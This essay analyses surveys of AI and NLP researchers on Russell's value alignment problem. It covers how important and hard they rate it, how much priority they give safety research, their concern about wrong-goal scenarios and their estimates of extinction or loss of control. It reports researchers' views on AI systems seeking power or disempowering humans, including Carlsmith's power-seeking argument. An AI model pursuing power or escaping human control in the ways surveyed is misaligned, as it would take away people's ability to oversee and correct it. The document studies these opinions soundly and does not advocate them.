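The two results for 2023 don't show whether a majority of researchers think the problem both very important and unusually hard. If 54 percent of respondents gave one answer and 57 percent gave the other, the share who gave both could be anywhere from 11 to 54 percent. The minimum is 11 percent because the two shares add up to 111 percent.

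If most respondents who call the problem important also call it hard, then most who take it seriously expect it to be difficult. With a small overlap between the two groups, many who call it important think it no harder than the usual work in AI, and many who call it hard doubt that it matters much. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so anyone can count the overlap.

Grace and colleagues break down several results on when HLMI will arrive and what effects it will have by region, employer, seniority and how much respondents had thought about the subject. They do not do this for the alignment problem's importance or difficulty, though anyone could use the same data to make those comparisons.

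The closest available comparison is of how likely respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was to have an extremely bad effect in the long run. Among those who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 71 percent gave this more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought about them little or very little.

Seniority made much less difference than how much thought respondents had already given the subject. In 2023, 58 percent of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 56 percent of those whose work had more than 10,000 citations. Researchers who have thought more about the subject may also differ from others on how important the alignment problem is, although the survey question did not specify what would cause the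 bad outcome.

### The claim of "broad support"

AI Impacts wrote in its summary of the first round that machine-learning researchers gave "broad support" to "the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". The first evidence it cited was that two thirds of them considered Russell's problem at least moderately important.

The figure is right, if a little low, since the three "yes" answers add up to 70 percent. Of all respondents, 39 percent rated the problem above "moderately important," 31 percent chose "moderately important," and 30 percent dismissed it as unimportant or not real. A writer who wanted to stress the doubts could have combined the last two groups and reported, just as accurately, that six in ten researchers did not consider the problem very important.

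AI Impacts' second piece of evidence was that a third of respondents thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as others in the field. But nearly two thirds thought it less valuable, so the result is poor support for the conclusion that researchers should be working on the problem now. The summary also noted that the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome and that nearly half wanted more safety research. Both results suggest concern about AI in general, but neither question mentions Russell's argument.

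The claim about premises has the weakest support, since respondents rated the passage only as a whole. The 2016 survey also included a different argument common in discussions of AI safety, in which AI systems take over nearly all research, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The table in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* shows that half of the respondents gave this argument a 40 percent chance or less of being broadly correct.

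A question from 2023 comes closer to Russell's premise about survival and resources. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not. This suggests that many of those who called the problem very important did not expect power-seeking machines within twenty years. It does not contradict the premise, which concerns any sufficiently capable system, whenever it is built.

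AI Impacts used the phrase "broad support" to describe earlier importance ratings, but it fits the later ones better. In 2023, 86 percent of respondents called the problem at least moderately important. That support did not extend to everything people say about the dangers of AI. When AI Impacts repeated its question about misunderstandings of AI research that year, 55 percent of the 671 people who answered attributed people's concerns almost entirely or to a large extent to such misunderstandings.

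## Whether to work on it now, and how much priority safety research deserves

Between the questions about importance and difficulty, ESPAI asked how valuable it is "to work on this problem today, compared to other problems in AI". Respondents chose one of five answers, from much less valuable to much more valuable.

In 2016, nearly two thirds of respondents thought the alignment problem less or much less valuable to work on than other problems, and only 1.4 percent thought it much more valuable. The ratings had gone up by 2022, but Grace and colleagues report that respondents in both 2022 and 2023 found the problem important and hard, but did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. In 2023, 31 percent chose one of the two "more valuable" answers. AI Impacts' account of the 2024 round covers the safety-priority item but not this question.

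Grace and colleagues also write that respondents have come to rate the problem as more "urgent" since 2016. The word fits the question only loosely, because a problem is urgent if waiting makes things worse, but work on it can also be valuable today because somebody has just found a good method.

### How many people the gap involves

In 2023, 31 percent of respondents thought the problem was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. That looks low, given that 54 percent called it at least very important and 57 percent called it harder than other problems in AI. At least 23 percent of respondents called it at least very important without thinking it more valuable to work on. The real share is probably larger, because the 23 percent figure assumes that everyone in the 31 percent also called the problem at least very important.

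The 2016 answers may be less puzzling. That year 61 percent rated the problem moderately important or lower, and nearly two thirds thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. These could be almost entirely the same people. Still, at least about a third of respondents must have rated the problem moderately important or higher and also thought it less valuable to work on.

Agreeing that an argument points at an important problem commits a researcher to much less than agreeing that people should work now to prevent a threat to human existence. Neither rating measures how researchers feel about the field or the people in it. A professor could call the problem very important and still advise a student to avoid it because she finds the existing papers vague or thinks they will not help the student get a job.

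### How an important problem can be a poor use of time

A rough calculation shows how someone can consider a problem enormously important and still prefer to work on something else:

value of a year's work = worth of a solution × rise in the chance of a timely solution.

In the table below, the numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| Problem | Worth of a solution | Rise in the chance from one year's work | Value of the year |
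|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment for highly capable systems | 10,000 | 0.001 percentage points | 0.1 |
| Speech recognition in noisy rooms | 10 | 5 percentage points | 0.5 |

A researcher with these estimates thinks solving value alignment is worth a thousand times as much as better speech recognition, but that a year spent on speech recognition is five times as valuable as a year spent on alignment. If she raised her estimate for alignment from 0.001 to 0.01 percentage points, the year on alignment would be worth twice as much as the year on speech recognition. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so two researchers who agree about the danger can easily disagree about what to work on.

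### Too early, or nothing promising to try

The word "today" gives respondents a reason to consider whether the work could wait. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. Someone who accepted that forecast might expect researchers to understand such machines far better in 30 years, and might suspect that much of the work before then would concern the wrong kind of machine.

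One argument for starting safety research now is that it could take decades. Another is that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could arrive well before the date by which forecasters give it a 50 percent chance. The combined forecast from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027, just four years later.

If the distance of HLMI were the main obstacle, the value ratings should have jumped between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast date for an even chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the pattern of answers stayed the same. The ratings had risen between 2016 and 2022, although the forecast date moved by only one year. This counts against the explanation, but not decisively. Twenty-four years until an even chance of HLMI is still far longer than a doctorate or a research grant, so respondents could move their forecasts much earlier and still think it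 was too early to start.

Respondents may instead have thought that nobody knew what to try. None of the Russell items measures this directly, and the difficulty ratings are the closest substitute. The value ratings rose along with the difficulty ratings between 2016 and 2022, which suggests that respondents who called the problem hard didn't mean it was hopeless. But the importance ratings also rose and could have outweighed any growing pessimism, so the totals are inconclusive.

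Research also changed in those years. By 2022, researchers were training language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which gave them a practical way to work on objectives that nobody can write down in full. That may have persuaded some respondents that the problem was worth working on, whatever they thought about how hard it was or when HLMI would arrive.

The gap can't come from a belief that a problem is important only if somebody has a reasonable way to attack it. Respondents who believed that would already have taken the lack of a method into account when they rated the problem's importance.

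### The competition, and how firmly respondents agreed

The other problems in AI include detecting tumors in medical scans, making self-driving cars safe and predicting the shapes of proteins. A researcher who thinks all of these and value alignment are very important can answer that alignment is "as valuable" to work on as the rest. That answer is consistent with her high rating of alignment, but it leaves her out of the 31 percent.

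Most respondents probably work on these other problems themselves, so calling alignment more valuable comes close to saying they chose the wrong research topic.

The comparison can't be the whole explanation, though, because the difficulty question uses the same comparison, and 57 percent of respondents rated alignment as harder than other problems. More of them thought alignment stood out in difficulty than in the value of working on it.

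ESPAI is also limited because it did not ask about any other research problem on the same scale. If respondents rated every problem in AI this way, a typical one should get about as many "more valuable" answers as "less valuable" ones. In 2016, alignment got far fewer "more valuable" answers than "less valuable" ones. It is hard to tell how unusual that was without ratings for other problems, such as robustness or privacy, because respondents might also give low ratings to most problems outside their own specialties.

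Many respondents may also have agreed with the passage without much conviction. They had just read a short argument by a well-known computer scientist, presented without objections. It is polite and easy to call his problem important and hard, but saying that it deserves researchers' time ahead of other work has consequences for what people should do. Shallow agreement would therefore produce the pattern in the data, with high ratings for importance and difficulty and a lower one for value.

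Respondents would also produce this pattern if they weighed the stakes against what research can achieve, as in the speech-recognition example. ESPAI could have tested which explanation was right by showing some respondents the passage together with the main objections to it. If their importance ratings were much lower, much of the original agreement was probably shallow.

The evidence is strongest against explanations that rely only on HLMI being far away or on the form of the question. It doesn't show whether respondents doubted that research done now could help or believed the argument less firmly than their importance ratings suggest.

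### The safety-priority item

Respondents to the safety-priority question could answer that society should prioritize AI safety research much less, less, about the same, more or much more compared with now.

The survey defined AI safety research as any AI-related research that mainly aims to minimize the potential risks of AI systems, as opposed to improving their capabilities. It excluded any reduction in risk that better capabilities would bring anyway. The question then gave four examples:

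- making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness
- research on long-term existential risks from AI systems
- formal verification for AI, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification
- policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI

Little of this is specifically about value alignment. Formal verification could prove that a route planner minimizes driving time as specified, even if the planner sends hundreds of cars past the primary school. The policy example is about increasing benefits, which isn't obviously safety research even by the survey's own definition. Only the work on existential risks comes close to the danger in the Russell passage, and it also covers other ways AI might threaten humanity.

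| Round | Share who wanted AI safety research prioritized more | People answering |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 49% | 167 |
| 2022 | 68% | 263 |
| 2023 | 70% | 1,329 |
| 2024 | 72% | at most 1,580 |

The increase of 19 points between 2016 and 2022 is twice its margin of error of 9.4 points. The later changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The margin is about 6 points for the change from 2022 to 2023, and it would be more than 3 points for the change from 2023 to 2024 even if all 1,580 respondents had answered the question. The figures support one large rise some time between 2016 and 2022, followed by several years in which about seven in ten respondents wanted safety research to have more priority.

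Respondents to this question compared the amount of safety research they wanted with the current amount, which could change between surveys. The percentage answering "more" could therefore stay the same even if the amount they wanted changed. Suppose 1 percent of AI research goes to safety, and a researcher who wants 3 percent answers "more". If safety's share later reaches 3 percent and she still answers "more", she must want a larger share than before. So if respondents thought society's effort on safety had grown after 2022, a steady 70 percent answering "more" would mean that many of them had raised their target.

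The question doesn't state how much safety research currently takes place, so respondents had to rely on their own impressions. Two people who want the same amount of research could give different answers because one has heard about more of the existing work.

A respondent who doesn't think AI is safe might also decline to ask for more safety research. He may suspect that the extra work would do little to make systems safer and would mostly help people lobby for bad regulation. The answer "about the same" does not distinguish him from a colleague who thinks the risks are small.

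### Adding an example about bias

In 2023, half of the respondents who received the question saw a fifth example of safety research: developing methods to identify, measure and mitigate biases in AI models. The other half saw only the original four. Respondents were assigned to the two lists at random, so a difference in their answers would have shown that the new example mattered.

Grace and colleagues compared the two groups' average answers with a Welch t-test. The averages differed by 0.03 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time (p = .564), so they combined the groups.

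With about 665 people in each group, the test could have missed a small effect, since the margin of error on a difference between the groups is about 5 percentage points for a share near 70 percent. But the result is good evidence that the new example did not cause a large shift, so the example is unlikely to have hidden a big change in opinion between 2022 and 2023.

The test does not show that respondents had value alignment in mind. They may have counted work on bias as safety research whether or not it was on the list, or they may have paid little attention to the examples and answered from a general idea of "AI safety". Either way, the percentage would measure support for something broader than alignment. Both groups also read the same definition, so the test can't show whether a different one would have changed their answers.

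### Why it is easier to ask for "more"

In 2023, 70 percent of respondents wanted AI safety research to get more priority, and 31 percent thought the alignment problem was more valuable to work on than other problems. If the groups asked each question were alike, at least 39 percent would have wanted more priority for safety research without considering alignment more valuable to work on than other problems.

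Taken literally, the two questions should have drawn more similar answers. Giving one kind of research more priority means taking priority away from something else. Someone who wants to move a researcher from computer vision to safety presumably thinks she would do more good there. If safety research meant only work on the alignment problem, anyone who wanted to move researchers into it should also have thought it more valuable than the work they would leave, at least for the next researcher to move.

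Respondents could have read the question less strictly. It doesn't specify what would lose out, so they could imagine new money from governments or companies and favor more safety research without ranking it above other work. The value question, however, asks for a comparison with everything else in AI.

The question about how much to prioritize safety research also groups together respondents with different worries. One might want more of it because hospitals use software that nobody can interpret, another because she fears human extinction, and a third because he wants proofs that an aircraft's control system works. All three would answer "more", but the first and third may not be thinking of anything like Russell's argument. Concern about interpretability alone could explain much of the support. In another 2023 question, 61 percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that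 users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for the systems' choices.

Researchers can also want more safety research without wanting slower AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose somewhat or much slower progress, 27 percent the current speed, and 39 percent somewhat or much faster progress. Supporters of safety research must therefore include many people who did not favor a slowdown.

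### The 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey conducted between the first two rounds of ESPAI. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had both worked on the 2016 round, ran it with four colleagues in September and October 2019. They emailed 3,030 researchers, some with papers at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and others from the 2015 group that had taken part in the first ESPAI. Of these, 524 (17 percent) completed at least part of the survey, and one respondent in ten won a $250 gift card.

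The team looked up public information on 446 of the people who didn't respond to the survey. Compared with this group, respondents were more likely to be doctoral students (33 percent against 20 percent) and to work in academia (80 percent against 68 percent), and their work was cited less on average.

The questionnaire published with the paper covers AI governance and doesn't include the Russell passage or any of the three Russell items, so it can't show whether researchers' views of Russell's problem changed before or after 2019. Its closest equivalents are a question about the priority of AI safety research and a rating of value alignment as an issue for companies and governments.

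#### More safety research, under another definition

Zhang and colleagues adopted their broader definition of AI safety research after consulting people who worked in the area. They gave three examples: making algorithms interpretable, making systems robust to unfamiliar conditions or to inputs designed to fool them, and making sure a system's behavior matches "the operator's true intentions".

The last example is closer to value alignment than most of ESPAI's, because an operator's true intentions include things the operator failed to state. But a system that perfectly follows a criminal's true intentions would also meet this description. The list leaves out existential risk and policy research, so a respondent could support everything on it without worrying about human extinction.

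The question asked how much the tech industry, academia, governments and others should prioritize this research relative to today.

| Answer | Number of respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 4 | 1% |
| Less | 11 | 4% |
| About the same | 68 | 24% |
| More | 109 | 38% |
| Much more | 84 | 30% |
| I don't know | 8 | 3% |

In total, 68 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority, or 70 percent of those who had an opinion. The paper compares this with a 2016 figure of 47 percent, slightly below the 49 percent that Grace and colleagues give, and says the new definition may explain some of the increase. If the definition made no difference, nearly all of the rise since 2016 had happened by 2019, well before ChatGPT drew wide public attention to AI. ESPAI's 2022 result, also 68 percent, is consistent with that, but the two surveys' results could match for different reasons.

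Support depended little on how well respondents said they knew AI safety research. Each additional point of familiarity, rated from 0 to 4, went with an increase of only 0.1 on the priority scale, which ran from −2 to 2. The paper does not mark this link as statistically significant. Support differed more by gender. Men, who were 91 percent of respondents, scored about half a point lower than others with similar familiarity, workplaces and education.

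#### Value alignment beside other issues

Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was for tech companies and governments to carefully manage thirteen issues over the next ten years. Each respondent rated five of the issues, chosen at random, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). One issue was making sure that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". They compared the results with those of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults.

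| Issue | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.59 | 2.53 |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 |
| Critical failures of AI systems | 2.57 | 2.47 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Medical diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 |
| Cyberattacks | 2.40 | 2.59 |
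| Value alignment | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Unemployment from automation | 2.27 | 2.50 |
| Bias in hiring | 2.18 | 2.54 |
| Competition between the US and China | 1.77 | 2.52 |

Value alignment came tenth among researchers and sixth among the public. The researchers' exact rank means little, because the margin of error on the difference between two of their averages is about 0.15. Alignment scored clearly below their top five issues, but not clearly below cyberattacks or medical diagnosis.

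An average of 2.35 still lies between "somewhat important" and "very important", though researchers put several other issues ahead of this one. ESPAI respondents similarly called Russell's problem important but did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems. Because this survey used neither the Russell passage nor its one-sided argument, the similar result suggests that the gap between importance and priority in ESPAI is not just a product of that passage.

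The wording may have lowered the rating. "Aligned with human values" is abstract, while the item on critical failures mentioned a regional power outage lasting several days and a trillion-dollar market crash. Both items concern AI systems that do serious damage by accident, and the one with concrete examples scored 0.22 points higher. Anyone who expected the danger to come after the ten-year limit would also give a lower rating.

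Regional differences are weak evidence that expectations about timing affected the ratings. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia rated value alignment at 2.51, compared with 2.23 for those from Europe and 2.18 for those from North America. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others did. People who expect such machines sooner have more reason to want companies and governments to deal with alignment within ten years. But each regional average comes from only 36 to 55 people, and researchers from different regions may differ in many other ways.

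## How much concern misaligned goals cause, and how likely a catastrophe is thought to be

A researcher can accept Russell's argument without worrying about it. Most people accept that a large asteroid could end civilization, but few worry about asteroids, because a collision in their lifetime is very unlikely. ESPAI has separate questions about whether researchers agree that things could go wrong in the way the argument describes, whether they think the danger deserves attention, and how likely they think it is. The answers to one question are poor predictors of the answers to the others.

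### Eleven scenarios

In 2023, Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme. Two scenarios are about wrong goals. One is "A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe", with the example of a system that develops and uses powerful weapons. In the other, AI systems that have "the wrong goals" gain a great deal of power, and people end up with less say in decisions.

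| Scenario | Place in 2023 | Substantial or extreme concern, 2023 | Substantial or extreme concern, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 1 | 86% | 83% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 2 | 79% | 77% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 3 | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI systems worsen economic inequality | 4 | 71% | 69–72% |
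| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 5 | 73% | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | 7 | over 30% | 43% or 46% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals reduce the role of humans | 10 | over 30% | 43% or 46% |

Grace and colleagues ordered their chart from most to least extreme concern, so the rankings here don't exactly follow the combined percentages. Biased AI systems that make injustice worse came sixth, and people spending less time with one another came eighth. Automation that leaves most people economically powerless came ninth, with 47 percent, and automation that leaves people struggling to find meaning came last.

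The 2024 figures are from Portfolio, which describes the two wrong-goal scenarios too briefly to show which got 46 percent. Either way, a large minority of researchers thought each scenario deserved serious concern, and far more were seriously concerned about deepfakes.

The thirty-year limit probably doesn't explain the low ranking, because the combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by a date well within that period. The wording of the scenarios may matter more. To be concerned about the catastrophe scenario, a respondent has to imagine a powerful system doing enormous damage because its goals were badly set. The misinformation scenario requires only that AI make false information easy to spread, which it was already visibly doing by October 2023.

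The scenario about humans' role in decisions has a different problem, which is that it describes no harm beyond the loss of that role. Some respondents may have regarded this loss as a disaster in itself, while others may have pictured software taking over decisions that people make badly.

Neither scenario matches the Russell passage exactly. "Goals not set right" suggests that somebody made a mistake in setting them, as in Russell's argument. "The wrong goals" could also cover goals that a system learned by accident in training or that a dictator gave it on purpose.

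### Likely, disastrous, or both

Grace and colleagues warn that respondents might call a scenario concerning because they think it is especially likely, especially disastrous, or both. The answers do not show which reason applied.

The problem affects the wrong-goal scenarios more than most. A respondent may be almost certain that AI will spread false information but expect the damage to be limited, though serious, while giving a wrong-goal catastrophe a 2 percent chance and expecting it to kill billions of people. With the same beliefs about both dangers, she will report extreme concern about false information and only a little about wrong goals if she judges by likelihood, and the reverse if she multiplies likelihood by harm.

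The ranking therefore shows how many researchers called each danger a substantial or extreme concern, by whatever standard they used. It doesn't show that they think wrong goals would do less harm than deepfakes, or that they consider a catastrophe from wrong goals improbable.

### What AI systems might be like in 2043

Respondents considered whether at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, several of which could make a catastrophe more or less likely. The traits concern alignment, trustworthiness, predictability, self-direction, capabilities and how easily users can get around a system's restrictions. Between 649 and 667 people judged each trait.

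The trait closest to Russell's claim about survival and resources was "take actions to attain power", the only one with a median answer below "even chance" (40 to 60 percent). Grace and colleagues note that this trait is arguably the most sinister of the eleven, because a prominent argument for extinction-level danger depends on it. The argument comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

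A probability below even chance can still justify considerable worry. The next answer down, "unlikely", covered probabilities from 10 to 40 percent, and few people would accept even a 10 percent risk of death. Respondents also disagreed about power-seeking, as they did about all eleven traits. No more than 55 percent of them chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait.

The statement is also worded "at least some", so a single leading system that seeks power would make it true, even if every other system were harmless. A respondent who thinks power-seeking systems are possible but rare should therefore give it a higher probability than the same statement about a typical system.

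The median respondent gave an even chance to another trait, that people could trust a system to explain its actions accurately. The median answer to a similar question about typical systems in 2028 was less optimistic: "unlikely". Respondents may have expected fifteen more years of progress, or thought it easier for some systems to be trustworthy than for typical ones. Accurate explanations would help with value alignment because engineers could learn a system's goals before it did any damage.

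### Three questions about extinction

In 2023, nearly every respondent also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the time limit.

| Question | What would cause the outcome | Time limit | People answering | Median | Gave 10% or more |
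|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Besides extinction, the outcome would include a future in which people survive but have permanently lost any say over what happens to them.

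A median of 5 percent means that at least half of the respondents answered 5 percent or less, but respondents disagreed widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2 percent to the general question, about three times the median.

The two averages can differ so much because a few high answers raise the mean. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent, the median would be 5 percent and the mean 16.4 percent. Most of them would consider the outcome improbable, and the three highest answers would account for most of the mean. Reporting only the mean would make the typical researcher sound more worried than he is, while giving the median alone would leave out the minority who think disaster quite likely.

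The question about loss of control comes closest of the three to the value alignment problem, but its median answer is not the probability of a catastrophe caused by a misspecified objective. People might lose control of AI because they depend on systems too complicated to replace, or because competing armies have handed decisions to machines that do exactly what their commanders asked. A misspecified objective could also do great harm through a system that people could have switched off but didn't.

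### Why the narrower question got the higher answer

Future AI advances could cause extinction through loss of control, but also in other ways, such as a war fought with AI weapons or a virus that terrorists design with an AI system's help. Respondents should therefore give the loss-of-control question a probability no higher than the one they give the general question.

No respondent made this mistake, because nobody saw both questions. The medians also make the two groups' answers look further apart than they were. People tend to give round numbers, so a median often jumps from 5 to 10 percent. On the general question, 47 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more. If another 4 percent of respondents had written 10 instead of 5, that median would also have been 10 percent.

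The 4-point difference between 47 and 51 percent is within its margin of error of 4.7 points, so it could be due to sampling error alone.

Chance alone is still a weak explanation. If respondents had been consistent, the general question should have drawn more answers of 10 percent or higher than the narrower one, unless hardly anyone thought that war, terrorism or other causes added to the risk. Chance would have had to hide that difference as well as produce the 4-point gap. Grace and colleagues also got medians of 5 and 10 percent from the same two questions in 2022, when only 149 and 162 people answered them.

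The wording probably contributed. When a question names a cause, people can imagine a specific story, and they often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer event that includes it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A respondent who reads about "future AI advances" may think of better translation and medical scans rather than losing control of AI.

Some respondents may also have misread the loss-of-control question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans were unable to control advanced AI. That probability could reasonably be higher than their answer to the general question. For instance, someone who sees a 20 percent chance of losing control, and a 30 percent chance of extinction if that happens, should answer 6 percent but would answer 30 percent if they misread the question.

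Extinction within a hundred years cannot be more likely than extinction at any time, and respondents' answers followed that logic. On the hundred-year question, 41 percent gave extinction at least a 10 percent chance, 6 points fewer than on the general question. That difference is larger than its margin of error of 4.6 points. AI Impacts points out that a 5 percent chance within a hundred years implies at least a 5 percent chance overall, so the two medians are consistent.

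### Extinction as one outcome among five

Nearly everyone who answered an extinction question had also assigned probabilities, adding up to 100 percent, to five possible long-run effects of HLMI. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, gives the average probabilities for the 2,704 people who assigned them.

| Long-run effect of HLMI on humanity | Median | Mean |
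|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than now | 10% | 23% |
| Good on balance | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

The mean for "extremely bad" is 9 percent, well below the 16.2 percent for the general extinction question. That is odd, since extinction is the survey's own example of an extremely bad outcome. Respondents giving the lower figure also assumed that HLMI would exist, which should, if anything, raise the chance of disaster. A difference in who answered can't explain the gap this time, because the general question went to a random subset of the same group.

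The form of the question is a likely reason. Respondents dividing 100 percent among five outcomes must take every point they give to extinction from the other four, while those filling in a blank can write 30 without considering what else might happen. A few respondents may also have thought that permanent disempowerment was only bad on balance.

In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. A researcher who is happy to work on AI and one who fears it may therefore give similar estimates of the chance of extinction.

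The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, with a margin of error of 4.5 points on the change. Respondents in 2023 expected HLMI much sooner than those in 2022 did, but they did not think the worst outcome was more likely. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 may explain some of the fall.

Grace and colleagues probably give the wrong figure for how many people with a lot or a great deal of prior thought gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance. They put the share at 71 percent, but they also report a median of 5 percent for those who had thought more, and if 71 percent of a group answered above 10 percent, its median must be above 10 percent. The 71 percent also fits badly with the overall share of 38 percent, because it would mean that almost nobody with a moderate amount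 of prior thought answered 10 percent or more. The gap was much smaller on the extinction questions, where people who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9 percent and those who had thought little gave 5 percent.

### The 2024 answers

The median answer to the general question rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in December 2024, according to Portfolio. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

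As with the loss-of-control question, the median makes a small difference look large. Portfolio reports that 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions in 2024 gave at least a 10 percent chance. Combining the three versions in the same way for 2023 gives about 47 percent. The increase is roughly 4.5 points with a margin of error of 3.2, so it is probably more than sampling error, but it raised the median to at least 10 percent only because it took the share past half. The increase could also reflect differences in who answered, or in how many people saw each version.

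In 2024, 26 percent of respondents thought there was at least a 25 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

The 51 percent who saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction slightly outnumber those who called either wrong-goal scenario a substantial or extreme concern. This difference is surprising, because a 10 percent chance of extinction seems like a strong reason for extreme concern. Some respondents may have expected the catastrophe to come from misuse or war rather than wrong goals, or to come after the thirty years that the scenarios covered. Others may have answered 10 percent without considering what it implied about how concerned they should be.

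### Lower estimates from other groups

A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Grace and colleagues, asked machine-learning researchers to rate the same five outcomes as the ESPAI surveys. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent, compared with 5 percent in the ESPAI rounds of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

They also cite a forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, who asked several groups in 2022 how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 4.75 percent among specialists in threats to human existence. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38 percent.

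Unlike ESPAI, Karger and colleagues set a deadline and did not count disempowerment, which might explain why their AI experts answered 3 percent and ESPAI respondents 5 percent. It can't explain why superforecasters gave a figure about eight times lower than the AI experts, since both groups answered the same question. The superforecasters may have been better at judging rare events, or they may have known less about AI, and the forecasts alone don't show which.

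### The NLP Community Metasurvey

Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in 2022 among researchers who publish at computational linguistics conferences. Grace and colleagues report that 327 people took part, about 5 percent of the target population of 6,323.

Respondents had to agree or disagree that it is "plausible" that decisions by AI or machine-learning systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who answered, 36 percent agreed and 64 percent disagreed. The margin of error is about 5 points if everyone who took part answered, so a clear majority rejected the statement.

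The statement covers much more than misaligned goals. If a country connected its nuclear missiles to software that detects attacks, the software could mistake a flock of birds for incoming warheads and start a war. Its objective, to answer real attacks and ignore everything else, would be exactly what the generals wanted, and the failure would be one of perception. The war would still be a catastrophe caused by a machine-learning system's decision, as would a massacre by autonomous weapons that carried out a tyrant's orders as intended.

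In another respect the statement is narrower than ESPAI's general question. A terrorist who uses an AI system to design a virus makes the fatal decision himself, so a respondent who feared this most could still disagree with the statement. A catastrophe after this century wouldn't count either.

The word "plausible" makes the result hard to compare with a probability. One researcher may call a 1 percent chance plausible, while another may use the word only for chances above 20 percent. Both could give the same probability in ESPAI but opposite answers in the Metasurvey. The result therefore does not show that 36 percent of language-processing researchers expected such a catastrophe, or that the other 64 percent thought it impossible.

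### The Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to separate the two judgments that ESPAI's concern question combines. In late 2025 they asked 272 international experts to rate 24 risks from AI and to estimate how likely each was to cause different degrees of harm over the next five years. They used a three-round Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

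The experts rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilization. If organizations and governments carried on as usual, the five most severe risks were likely to be:

- AI systems with dangerous capabilities
- competition between developers or countries
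- weapons and cyberattacks
- the centralization of power
- false information

AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's were not among the five. The closest was dangerous capabilities, which had an average severity of 3.49 and a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm (95 percent interval: 16.9 to 26.4). Its description includes deception, weapons development and self-replicating systems, and lists malicious people, misaligned AI systems and system failure as possible sources of harm. An expert worried only about misuse could therefore rate this risk as highly as one worried only about misaligned goals.

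Like ESPAI respondents, the experts were more worried about false information than about many other dangers. They ranked it high even though they had been told to consider how bad the harm would be, which suggests that researchers don't worry about false information only because it is common.

The 21.5 percent is not directly comparable to ESPAI's 5 or 10 percent. Damage of more than $100 billion, which a bad hurricane can cause, is far less severe than the end of humanity, and so more likely. The five-year limit has the opposite effect, making the outcome less likely than it would be under ESPAI's general question, which has no deadline.

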